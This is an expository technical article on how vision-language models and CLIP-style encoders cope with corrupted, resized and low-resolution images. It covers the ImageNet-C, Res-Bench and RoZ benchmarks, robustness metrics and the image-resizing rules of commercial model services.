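# Robustness of vision-language and multimodal models to corrupted images

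## How a multimodal model reads an image, and how corruption is measured

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and answers in words. People use these models to describe photographs, read receipts, follow video and control robots. Many of the images they supply are noisy, out of focus, dim, heavily compressed or badly resized. Researchers call such a defect a corruption if no attacker caused it. Robustness to corruption is how well a model keeps answering correctly despite these defects.

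Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, showed GPT-4V, an early image-reading model from OpenAI, a photograph of a sheep with an ear tag and asked what was on the sheep and how confident the model was. GPT-4V identified the tag, and did so again after the researchers added faint Gaussian noise, the random variation in pixel values that camera sensors produce in poor light. At the second of five noise strengths, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, only wool, with 95% confidence, the same figure as for the clean photograph. At the fourth, it reported a blue blanket. It declined to give a definite answer only at the fifth. GPT-4V is an old model and one photograph proves little about models in general, but the question and the underlying photograph stayed the same, and the user could not have told from the wrong answer at the second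 strength that noise had affected it.

### From pixels to words

Software first resizes the photograph. Many vision encoders (the networks that turn an image into vectors, or lists of numbers) accept only a square of fixed size, often 224 pixels on a side, though newer systems may cut a large picture into tiles and encode each one separately. Shrinking a picture removes detail. If a square photograph is 2,240 pixels wide, an ear tag 80 pixels across is only 8 pixels across when it reaches the encoder. Shrinking can also reduce noise if the resizing method averages neighbouring pixels. The encoder therefore receives a somewhat different corruption from the one a person sees on a screen.

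Most current encoders are Vision Transformers, which divide the image into a grid of square patches. In ViT-B/16, each patch is 16 pixels wide, so a 224 × 224-pixel image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map converts each patch into a vector, and the encoder adds information about the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every vector takes in a weighted mixture of the others. By the end, each vector reflects the whole image as well as its own patch, so damage in one corner can alter the vectors for another.

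These vectors represent meaning more than appearance. According to *CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the features used for object recognition and question answering tend to discard texture, edge detail and colour distribution. In the usual design, the language model has no access to the original pixels, so it cannot recover details that the encoder dropped.

The projector then converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can take as input, called visual tokens. It may be only one or two simple layers. *Response Wide Shut* (2025) notes that the BLIP family of models uses a more elaborate module called a Q-Former, which gathers information from the encoder's vectors through cross-attention. The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends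 it to the sequence and repeats. It does this for any image, even when the visual tokens carry little information. A refusal like GPT-4V's at the fifth strength is also generated text, which the model may or may not produce.

Many of the encoders in these systems learned from captions. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs from the web. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, summarise the method: an image encoder and a text encoder train together to predict which image in a batch belongs with which text. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the vectors of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant, training lowers

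$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

for each image, and the mirror-image quantity for each caption. The true pair's similarity goes up and the mismatched ones go down, hence the name contrastive training.

An encoder trained in this way can classify images without labelled examples of the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a short phrase such as "a photo of a large sheep", the text encoder turns the phrases into vectors, and the predicted class is the one whose vector is closest to the image's vector. CLIP's developers combined 80 phrasings per class to make the result less dependent on wording. Because the procedure tests the encoder without a language model attached, it is useful for finding where corruption causes errors.

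### Corruption, natural shift and attack

The standard way to test robustness to image corruption predates multimodal models. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used software to damage the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The resulting 75 versions of the validation set make up ImageNet-C.

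| Family | Corruption types, with the causes they imitate |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light); shot noise (the discrete nature of light); impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus; frosted glass; motion (a fast-moving camera); zoom (a camera rushing towards the object) |
| Weather | snow; frost (ice crystals on a lens or window); fog; brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | contrast; elastic distortion (stretching of small regions); pixelation (enlargement of a low-resolution image); JPEG compression |

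The software varies the damage from image to image where it can, so each foggy image gets a different fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich also asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles damage it hasn't been trained on. That condition is hard to meet for an encoder trained on data from the web. *Response Wide Shut* presumes that common corruptions are prevalent in large training sets, and hardly anyone outside the developer can check how much blur or JPEG damage a model's training data contained. For such models, an ImageNet-C score measures how well they handle these corruptions, but it may be a poor guide to how well they handle unfamiliar ones.

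Later benchmarks keep the scheme but change the details. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) use three severity levels, set their own strengths even for corruption types shared with ImageNet-C, and add upsampling, watermarks, text overlays and flips. Hao and colleagues also use three levels, for 16 corruption types that include lens flare, scan lines and graffiti. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a deterministic version of the ImageNet-C scheme for multimodal models, so differences between models can't come from random variation in the corruptions. Severity has no common unit across these benchmarks, so "high" blur in one may be milder than "mid" blur in another. A level that looks worse to a person is also not guaranteed to be harder for a model, and Saxena and colleagues treat that link as an assumption to test.

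Robustness is harder to measure with questions than with labels, because corruption can change the correct answer or make it impossible to determine. A photo of a dog keeps its label when fog is added, but one question in Borszukovszki and colleagues' set asks for the colour of a plane, which can't be answered once the picture is turned grey. Another asks whether a man is right-handed, and a horizontal flip reverses the answer. They left out motion blur and zoom blur because these may change what a picture means, and they concede that questions about some of their most distorted images became impossible to answer. Part of any drop in performance at the highest severity may therefore be unavoidable for any model.

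Adversarial perturbation is a different matter. There someone searches for the small change to the pixels that will do the most harm to one particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in two expressions. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with label $y$, and a set of corruptions $C$, corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right],$$

the chance of a correct answer averaged over corruptions that take no account of the model. Adversarial robustness is

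$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big),$$

the same chance under the worst addition $\delta$ that stays within a small budget $b$. The first is an average and the second a minimum, so a good value for one gives no assurance about the other. Strictly, the average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. ImageNet-C's summary score weights all 15 equally, which suits nobody's deployment exactly: a document scanner never meets snow.

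*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a distribution shift natural if the test set uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Corruptions are therefore synthetic, as are adversarial examples and artistic restyling. The paper's natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a new collection that reproduces the original ImageNet test set; ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes; and ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only photographs that an older network had misclassified.

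In a synthetic design, each corrupted image has a clean version with the same content and label, so any difference in accuracy comes from the corruption. With a natural shift, the photographs themselves are different and may also differ in difficulty, but they contain variation that nobody thought to program. A blurred photo from a real phone falls between the two. It has a defect that ImageNet-C imitates, but nobody altered the photo, and there is no clean version to compare it with.

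### Scores for the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on the original images, and corrupted accuracy the share on their damaged copies. A test needs both. Hao and colleagues fault R-Bench, an earlier benchmark, for supplying degraded images without clean counterparts, which makes it hard to say how much of a low score the degradation caused. Given both figures, one can subtract to get the drop in percentage points or divide to get retention:

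$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

Mean corruption error, the score that came with ImageNet-C, starts from error rates instead. For one corruption type, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for a reference model:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}.$$

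The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types, as a percentage. Lower is better, and a score of 100 is on par with the reference model. Dividing by the reference model's error keeps hard corruptions such as fog from dominating easier ones such as brightness. The original reference was AlexNet, an early image classifier, but Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do. Saxena and colleagues use whichever of their own models has the lowest clean accuracy on each benchmark. mCE figures that use different references can't be compared with each other.

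Taori and colleagues add two measures because clean accuracy confounds the others: a model that is better at everything will usually do better on damaged images too. Effective robustness asks how far a model exceeds what its clean accuracy would lead one to expect. They plot clean against shifted accuracy for a reference set of ordinary models, rescale both axes with the logit function $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the ends of the scale, and fit a straight line. If $\beta$ denotes the prediction that the line gives, effective robustness is

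$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}).$$

A model's effective robustness depends on which models are used to fit the reference line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), for instance, fits the line to models trained on ImageNet and measures a CLIP model's effective robustness as its height above that line. Taori and colleagues warn that other distribution shifts may follow other trends, and that factors besides clean accuracy, such as architecture, may matter.

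Relative robustness is a modified model's accuracy on shifted images minus that of the model it came from. This measure is useful because a modification can raise $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both clean and shifted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich use "relative" differently, for a variant of mCE that compares a model's increase in error from clean to corrupted images with the reference model's increase. Here the term always has Taori and colleagues' meaning.

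A hypothetical pair of models from their paper shows how far the measures can disagree. Model A scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose also that the shift is a single corruption at one severity, and that the reference model for corruption error has a 50% error rate on it. Finally, suppose that the fitted line predicts 70% accuracy on shifted images for a model with A's clean accuracy and 80% for one with B's, and that B is a modified version of A.

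| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 5 points | 14 points |
| Retention | 94% | 84% |
| Corruption error | 50 | 48 |
| Effective robustness | +5 points | −4 points |
| Relative robustness, B against A | – | +1 point |

Model B is the better choice for noisy images because it is one point more accurate on them, but the modification made the model more sensitive to noise. Both conclusions follow from the same four accuracies, so calling one model "more robust" means little without naming the measure.

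### What a model can answer without the image

All of these measures assume that a correct answer came from the picture, which is often untrue when the system includes a language model. A model can answer that a banana is yellow without any picture, because its training text makes that the likely answer. This expectation from words alone is called the language prior. In multiple-choice tests, a model can also answer correctly by guessing, which is right 25% of the time with four options, or by using options whose wording gives the answer away.

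To measure how much a model gets from these sources, Saxena and colleagues asked it the same questions without the images. The resulting accuracy is the no-image baseline. It depends on both the model and the test, since one language model may guess better than another from the same words. They use this baseline to define two more measures, visual gain and relative corruption error, which express damage as a share of what the image contributed.

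A high no-image baseline makes corruption look less harmful. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test with the images and 50% without them, and a corruption destroys half of what the images contributed. The score falls by 15 points to 65%, and retention is 81%. On another test with the same clean score but a baseline of 20%, the same proportional loss lowers the score by 30 points to 50%, and retention is 62.5%. Retention is higher on the first test only because the model gets more of its questions right without the images. A score can also fall below the baseline, because a damaged image can lead the model to a wrong answer that it would not have given from the text alone.

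Test designers can exclude questions that are answerable without the image. MMStar's makers verified that all 1,500 of its questions require the image, according to Hao and colleagues. A no-image baseline is still needed, because a later language model may know or guess more than the models available for that check.

GPT-4V's answer about the sheep, "Just wool-covered, typical for a sheep", may partly reflect the language prior, since one could say the same of most sheep without looking. But the noisy photograph still showed wool, and we can't tell from the transcript alone whether the answer came from the remaining pixels or from the word "sheep" in the question.

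## Resizing, tiling and input resolution

Resizing happens before an image reaches the vision encoder and can by itself make a sharp scan illegible. How much detail survives depends largely on which of three input designs the model uses. A square scan, 1,344 pixels on each side with letters 12 pixels tall, illustrates the differences.

### Fixed, tiled and native-resolution input

Early multimodal models resized every image to one fixed size. LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind, has a CLIP encoder with a 336 × 336-pixel input, according to *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026). The encoder divides the image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. A 1,344 × 1,344-pixel scan with letters 12 pixels tall, for example, has to shrink by a factor of four to fit, which leaves the letters 3 pixels tall. A capital E needs five rows of pixels to keep its three bars apart,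 so most of the text becomes unreadable however good the language model is. If an image isn't square, the software must also stretch, crop or pad it.

The result also depends on how the software computes the new pixels. Suppose the scan contains a black line one pixel wide. Averaging each 4 × 4 block turns the line light grey. Keeping only every fourth pixel either preserves the line at full strength or deletes it, depending on where it falls. This method can also turn a fine regular pattern into a coarse one that isn't on the page. Enlarging causes other artefacts, such as soft edges and faint halos, because the software has to estimate pixels missing from the original image.

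A tiled model encodes an image in several pieces, each at the model's fixed input size. The software chooses a grid, resizes the image to fill it, cuts the image into tiles and encodes each tile separately. It usually adds a thumbnail, the whole image shrunk to the size of one tile. For models of the LLaVA-NeXT type, *CARES* (2025) gives a maximum of 2 × 2 tiles plus the thumbnail, with 576 tokens for each. The scan then shrinks to 672 × 672 pixels, its letters are 6 pixels tall, and the language model receives 5 × 576 = 2,880 visual tokens. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) explains that InternVL, another open family, allows up to 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and reduces each one to 256 tokens. The scan fills a 3 × 3 grid of these tiles exactly, so its letters keep their full height.

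When an image is tiled, the encoder processes each tile independently, so a word that crosses a tile border is split in two, and only the thumbnail shows it whole. InternVL chooses the grid by aspect ratio and uses the pixel count only to break ties, so a 400 × 300 photograph gets the same 4 × 3 grid as a 4,000 × 3,000 one. The software then has to enlarge the smaller photograph to 1,792 × 1,344 pixels to fill the tiles.

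Native-resolution models such as Qwen2.5-VL accept a patch grid of any shape, up to a limit, so the number of visual tokens varies with image size. The scan gives 96 × 96 = 9,216 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. If the model merges each 2 × 2 group of patches into one token, the language model receives 48 × 48 = 2,304 tokens. It would receive only 16 tokens from a square image 112 pixels wide. The software also shrinks images that exceed the limit, and *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) describes the lost detail as irrecoverable.

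| Design | Size after resizing | Visual tokens | Letter height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 336 pixels | 336 × 336 | 576 | 3 pixels |
| 2 × 2 tiles of 336 pixels, with thumbnail | 672 × 672 | 2,880 | 6 pixels (3 in the thumbnail) |
| 3 × 3 tiles of 448 pixels, with thumbnail | 1,344 × 1,344 | 2,560 | 12 pixels (4 in the thumbnail) |
| Native, one token per 28 × 28 pixels | 1,344 × 1,344 | 2,304 | 12 pixels |

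The 2 × 2 scheme uses the most tokens but still shrinks the letters to half size, so token count is a poor guide to legibility unless the number of pixels each token covers is also known.

### Accuracy at different resolutions

*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) is the broadest test of multimodal language models across input sizes. A longer preprint of the same study, *Res-Bench* (2025), adds results for each sub-task. The researchers started with 69,840 questions from 13 existing benchmarks and kept only those with images larger than 1,344 pixels in both dimensions. They discarded questions that both GPT-4o and a large InternVL model could answer without the image, then reviewed the rest by hand, leaving 1,200 questions, 200 for each of six abilities. They shrank each image to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side, and tested eight models.

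They measured average accuracy and the rank correlation between resolution and accuracy. For stability they added up the absolute changes between neighbouring sizes. If $a_i$ is the accuracy at the $i$-th size, the Absolute Continuous Error is

$$\text{ACE} = \sum_{i=1}^{11} \left|a_{i+1} - a_i\right|.$$

A relative version divides ACE by average accuracy. Li and colleagues treat a high ACE as a sign of fluctuation, but the formula counts gains as well as losses. If accuracy never falls, ACE equals the total rise, as it does for MiniCPM-o-2.6 (22.2 points). The last column below therefore adds up only the falls, calculated from the published accuracies.

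| Model | Input design | 112 px | 448 px | 896 px | 1,344 px | ACE | Falls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | proprietary | 42.0% | 57.1% | 59.6% | 59.5% | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 42.3% | 51.0% | 54.8% | 56.7% | 15.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | native | 36.2% | 53.2% | 59.8% | 59.9% | 29.9 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-VL | native | 36.9% | 51.2% | 56.8% | 57.3% | 22.6 | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | tiled | 42.0% | 51.5% | 53.7% | 53.8% | 15.9 | 2.1 |
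| InternVL-2.5 | tiled | 40.3% | 53.3% | 55.7% | 55.6% | 17.0 | 0.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | tiled | 36.3% | 50.3% | 55.1% | 58.5% | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | fixed | 33.3% | 38.0% | 40.0% | 40.4% | 10.9 | 1.9 |

Averaged over all tasks, accuracy changes fairly smoothly, rising steeply up to about 450 pixels and then leveling off. The largest single drop is 2.1 points, for Qwen2.5-VL between 1,008 and 1,120 pixels. An accuracy near 60% on 1,200 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even that drop may be due to chance. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' description of performance that "fluctuates unpredictably".

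The average hides large differences between tasks. On the fitted lines, going from 112 to 1,344 pixels adds about 2 points for judging a picture's overall scene or style and about 46 points for reading text, most of it once the letters become legible. The curves for single sub-tasks are jagged, but some sub-tasks have very few questions. GPT-4o's score on statistics problems drops from 29.2% to 20.8% between the two smallest sizes, a difference of two questions out of 24, and the researchers ran the proprietary models only once. Individual answers may still change from one size to the next. *Can't Find Waldo* scores this separately by comparing a model's answers to resized versions of the same image, and it attributes the instability to how the image is divided into tokens.

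Li and colleagues also conclude that native-resolution models reach higher peak accuracy, while tiled models hold up better at small image sizes. Qwen2.5-VL, a native-resolution model, does reach a higher peak, but the tiled MiniCPM-o-2.6 loses almost as large a share of its accuracy at 112 pixels. Kimi-VL (native) and LLaVA-OneVision (tiled) have the same average accuracy of 51.9%. The five models also differ in training data and language model, so the comparison is weak evidence about input design. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and current systems may behave differently.

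Encoders without a language model start to lose accuracy at lower resolutions than models that have one. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested zero-shot classification with 66 encoders on 15 datasets. They shrank each image to between 16 and 128 pixels with bicubic interpolation, and the usual preprocessing then enlarged it again. For EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, a CLIP-style encoder, average accuracy was 69.6% at the normal 224 pixels, 65.2% at 64, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16. Larger encoders generally kept more of their accuracy. Naming the main subject of a photo evidently takes far fewer pixels than answering most of the questions in Res-Bench.

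Pathak and colleagues also found a flaw in retention, which they call relative robustness. One model identified aircraft types with 2.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 1%. At 16 pixels it fell to 1%, pure chance, yet its retention was 37%, among the highest in the study. They therefore multiply retention by

$$1 - e^{-200\,(a - g)^2},$$

where $a$ is clean accuracy and $g$ is guessing accuracy, both as fractions. The factor is close to 1 for a competent model. For the aircraft example it lowers the score from 37% to about 2%.

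### Separating lost detail, interpolation and token count

A smaller image contains less detail. Resizing may also introduce interpolation artefacts and change the number of visual tokens to one that was unusual in the language model's training. For a native-resolution model in Li and colleagues' main test, all of these change together, so their effects can't be separated. The same problem affects *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), which resized images to between 128 and 2,048 pixels. With small images, the model reasoned at greater length and was less accurate, but the experiment can't separate the effect of less detail from that of fewer tokens.

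In Pathak and colleagues' design, every image is resized back to the encoder's usual size before encoding, so the token count can't explain the fall from 69.6% to 28.1%. The fall must come from lost detail and interpolation, though the share due to each is unknown.

The best evidence on the effect of token count alone is a padding experiment by Li and colleagues. They placed small images on a larger blank canvas, which adds tokens but no detail. The unpadded scores match those of Qwen2.5-VL. With 224-pixel images, accuracy was 44.5% without padding and between 43.4% and 45.3% with it. With 448-pixel images, it was 53.2% without padding and between 52.5% and 55.3% with it. The same model gains more than 15 points when a real 1,344-pixel image replaces a 224-pixel one, so a short token sequence explains little of the accuracy lost at low resolution. However, padding leaves the picture itself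 on the same few tokens, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would do better with the same content spread over more of them.

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* kept the source images and model size fixed, raised the number of visual tokens, and found substantial accuracy gains on several benchmarks for both InternVL and Qwen3-VL. In both designs, a larger token allowance normally means the image is shrunk less, so the extra tokens probably added detail.

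Super-resolution models, which generate plausible fine detail, can recover some of the accuracy lost to low resolution, but they can lower it further on very small images. When Li and colleagues used one to double the size of 224-pixel images, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.3%, about a third of the way to the 53.2% scored on real 448-pixel images. They did not test plain enlargement, so some of the gain may be due to the added tokens. In Pathak and colleagues' test on 16-pixel images, where the generated detail is mostly wrong, five super-resolution methods all lowered accuracy, from 25.0% to between 8.8% and 20.9%.

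Interpolation remains the least understood of the three. Neither *LR0.FM* nor *Res-Bench* compares several resampling methods at the same reduction factor, which would isolate its effect. Pathak and colleagues report that encoders with 336-pixel inputs are generally less robust than their 224-pixel counterparts. They suspect the cause is the extra enlargement, which is 21-fold from 16 pixels instead of 14-fold, but those encoders also differ in training. Saxena and colleagues see some of their largest drops from a resampling corruption called "upsample", which suggests the effect of interpolation can be serious. *ResVision* (2026) found that in a Qwen model, fine structure present in the first patch vectors was weaker and harder to distinguish in the final visual tokens. Resizing changes how that structure is distributed across tokens, so it can alter what survives even if the resized image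 looks fine to a person.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to cope with unfamiliar sizes by fine-tuning a small Qwen2.5-VL model on 628 images, each at all 12 sizes. Average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, while ACE barely changed, from 22.4 to 22.0 points. Most of the gain came from spatial questions, the subject of the training images. There was no comparison model trained only on full-size images, so it is unclear whether the mix of sizes caused the gain.

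### What commercial services do to an image

Users of commercial models rarely choose the input size. In late 2026, three large developers' services all resized big images by default, but under different rules.

OpenAI publishes image size limits for each model and "detail" setting. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image's original dimensions, up to 65,535 pixels on a side, and rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. GPT-5.4 by default shrinks images to at most 2,048 pixels on a side and 2,500 patches. GPT-4o first fits the image into a 2,048-pixel square and then reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels. The setting names can be misleading, because "low" on GPT-5.4 allows 6,144 patches and "high" only 2,500. A 2,048 × 2,048 image therefore keeps its size on "low" but shrinks to 1,600 × 1,600 on "high".

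Claude models use one token per 28 × 28 pixels. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude 4.7 and later models accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens, while older models accept up to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. Both limits apply, and the token limit is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under 1,568 pixels, but the page would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so it is shrunk to 924 × 1,307 pixels for an older model.

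Under these rules, 12-pixel letters reach the models at the following heights:

| Model, default setting | 1,344 × 1,344 scan | 3,840 × 2,160 screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 pixels | 12 pixels |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 pixels | 6.4 pixels |
| GPT-4o | 6.9 pixels | 4.3 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 12 pixels | 8.1 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 9.8 pixels | 4.6 pixels |

Google's *Media resolution* states limits for Gemini in tokens, with a maximum of 1,120 per image at the recommended "high" setting. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) estimated the corresponding pixel sizes by placing printed codes on canvases of different sizes and recording the smallest letters that Gemini Flash could read. If the service shrinks a large canvas, letters on it must be taller in the original file to stay readable. The results are consistent with images being shrunk to a longer side of about 1,300 pixels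 on the "low" setting, 1,700 on "medium", 2,300 to 2,600 on "high" and 3,100 to 3,400 on "ultra high". These estimates assume that the service does not shrink a 1,024-pixel canvas at the top setting.

Unnoticed resizing can distort comparisons between models. If someone sends the same 4K screenshot to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 at default settings, one model receives letters almost twice as tall as the other's, so part of any difference in score comes from resizing. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* capped its images at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels for every model, but LLaVA-1.5 then shrank them to 336 × 336, while InternVL2 applied its own dynamic resolution.

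Shrinking an image can also weaken noise, which complicates corruption tests. If the software averages pixels, shrinking by a factor of $k$ reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise by about the same factor. An older Claude model receives a 4K image shrunk 2.6-fold, so averaging would reduce noise added at full size to well under half its strength. The model can look robust to noise because of its low resolution limit, but the same limit will make small text harder for it to read.

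Anthropic lets users mark an image so that the service returns an error instead of shrinking it, so researchers can confirm the size the model received. Alternatively, they can shrink every image beforehand to a size that none of the services will resize. This compares the models at the same image size but hides any advantage of those that accept more pixels.

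## Zero-shot classification by CLIP-style encoders on corrupted images

In 2021, CLIP's developers reported that it reduced the robustness gap, the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on shifted images, by up to 75%. According to Wang and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP did this while matching the ImageNet accuracy of a standard model trained on that dataset. The tests used seven natural distribution shifts, including sketches and video frames, so they did not establish whether training on captions also helps with noise, blur or compression.

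### CLIP and supervised encoders on ImageNet-C

Wang and colleagues studied that question with a benchmark called RoZ. They paired CLIP encoders with supervised encoders of the same architecture, trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Two pairs are ResNets, convolutional networks that pass small filters over the image, and two are Vision Transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which divide the image into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide. Corrupted accuracy in the table is the average over all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and five severities. Retention is calculated from the published accuracies.

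| Architecture | Supervised: clean | Corrupted | Retention | CLIP: clean | Corrupted | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 39.17% | 51% | 59.85% | 26.67% | 45% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 44.10% | 57% | 62.32% | 32.07% | 51% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.73% | 50.79% | 65% | 63.40% | 40.31% | 64% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.20% | 60.12% | 71% | 68.43% | 43.87% | 64% |

These clean accuracies come from RoZ's ImageNet-C table. Its table of natural shifts gives slightly different ones, such as 66.94% for CLIP ViT-B/16.

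CLIP has lower corrupted accuracy and lower retention than its supervised counterpart in all four pairs. It is more accurate in only one of the 60 comparisons by corruption type, ViT-B/32 on snow (34.29% versus 31.50%). However, CLIP's accuracy drops by fewer percentage points in three of the four pairs, and in the fourth, ViT-B/16, the drops are similar (24.6 points for CLIP and 24.1 for the supervised model). The supervised ViT-B/16 is 15.8 points more accurate than CLIP on clean images and 16.3 points more accurate on corrupted ones, so nearly all of CLIP's deficit in this pair is already present on clean images.

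Results on natural shifts are quite different. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, CLIP ViT-B/16 beats the supervised ViT-B/16 by 77.82% to 50.89%. It also leads on sketches, by 48.47% to 38.10%. Both CLIP ResNets beat their supervised counterparts on six of the seven shifts, but CLIP ViT-B/16 leads on only three and CLIP ViT-B/32 on two, renditions and sketches. CLIP's lead in raw accuracy over a strong supervised transformer is therefore mostly on artwork. Its near-equal scores on several other shifts still count as effective robustness, because its clean accuracy is about 15 to 17 points lower.

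CLIP's advantage on artwork does not extend to Stylized ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs that a program has restyled with the textures of paintings. CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 25.76% on it, while the supervised ViT-B/16 scores 36.36%.

RoZ also includes ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich's test of stability, which uses short sequences of frames in which a perturbation, such as added noise or a slight rotation, changes gradually. The flip rate measures how often the predicted class changes between frames, as a percentage of AlexNet's rate. It is 33.15 for the supervised ViT-B/16 and 64.85 for CLIP's ViT-B/16. CLIP's rate is about twice the supervised model's in all four pairs, and CLIP ResNet-50, at 113.69, changes its prediction more often than AlexNet. Flip rate does not measure correctness, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would score zero. CLIP's rates may be high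 partly because class names receive very similar scores, which a tiny change in the image can reorder.

### How much depends on the comparison

Comparing encoders of different architectures leads to a different conclusion. CLIP ViT-B/32 is almost 13 points less accurate than the supervised ResNet-50 on clean images but slightly more accurate on corrupted ones (40.31% against 39.17%). Someone who tested only these two models would conclude that training on captions makes an encoder much more robust.

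Averages for the four corruption families, calculated from RoZ's individual results, show where the lead comes from.

| Family | Supervised ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Supervised ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 26.7% | 35.4% | 42.3% |
| Blur | 35.1% | 35.7% | 48.0% |
| Weather | 46.1% | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| Digital | 45.6% | 45.0% | 62.0% |

CLIP ViT-B/32 is well ahead on noise and roughly level or behind on everything else. The supervised ViT-B/32 does even better on noise, so the transformer architecture and its training recipe could explain the lead even without caption supervision. Architecture also matters among the CLIP encoders. ResNet50x16, a greatly scaled-up ResNet, beats ViT-B/16 by 2.2 points on clean images but trails it by 2.5 on corrupted ones.

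Supervised encoders also have an advantage because they learned the test's 1,000 labels from other ImageNet photographs, while CLIP relies on the class names. To check whether better wording would close the gap, Wang and colleagues searched automatically for phrases that improve CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. For ViT-B/16, the new phrases raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and corrupted accuracy by 0.3, so wording evidently explains little of the difference.

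The supervised transformers may have been trained on more than ImageNet. Wang and colleagues describe their standard models as trained on the 2012 ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.3 million images, but 84.20% is a high score for a ViT-B/16 trained on that alone. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, list a ViT-B/16 with a clean accuracy of 85.5% that was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection roughly ten times larger. The similar score suggests, but doesn't prove, that RoZ's model also had extra training data. If it did, the ViT-B/16 pair compares training on captions with training on ImageNet plus a large amount of other labelled data.

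Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, is a further complication. Li, Klein and colleagues cite a finding by Mintun and colleagues that augmentations proposed for robustness worked well only because they resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions. A supervised model trained with strong augmentation may therefore have seen similar corruptions during training. CLIP's developers used only random cropping, so any blur or noise in its training images came from the web images themselves.

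Effective robustness adjusts for clean accuracy but not for augmentation or extra data. By this measure, Wang and colleagues find that CLIP is comparable to standard models on the synthetic shifts and attacks in RoZ. CLIP is thus about as robust to corruption as expected from its clean accuracy, but more robust than expected on natural shifts.

### How corruption shifts the image vectors

In zero-shot classification, corruption causes an error when it moves the image's vector closer to a wrong class name's vector than to the correct one's. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Bao and colleagues of how this happens in CLIP encoders. As severity increases, image vectors bunch together both within and across classes, which Bao and colleagues call embedding variance collapse.

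A simplified model shows why bunching is a problem for zero-shot classification. Let $v$ be an image's vector and $t_a$ and $t_b$ the vectors of two class names. The classifier prefers class $a$ if the margin $v \cdot (t_a - t_b)$ is positive. Now suppose that corruption pulls every image towards a common point $m$, leaving only a fraction $\alpha$ of its original distance from that point. The new margin is

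$$\alpha \, v \cdot (t_a - t_b) + (1-\alpha)\, m \cdot (t_a - t_b).$$

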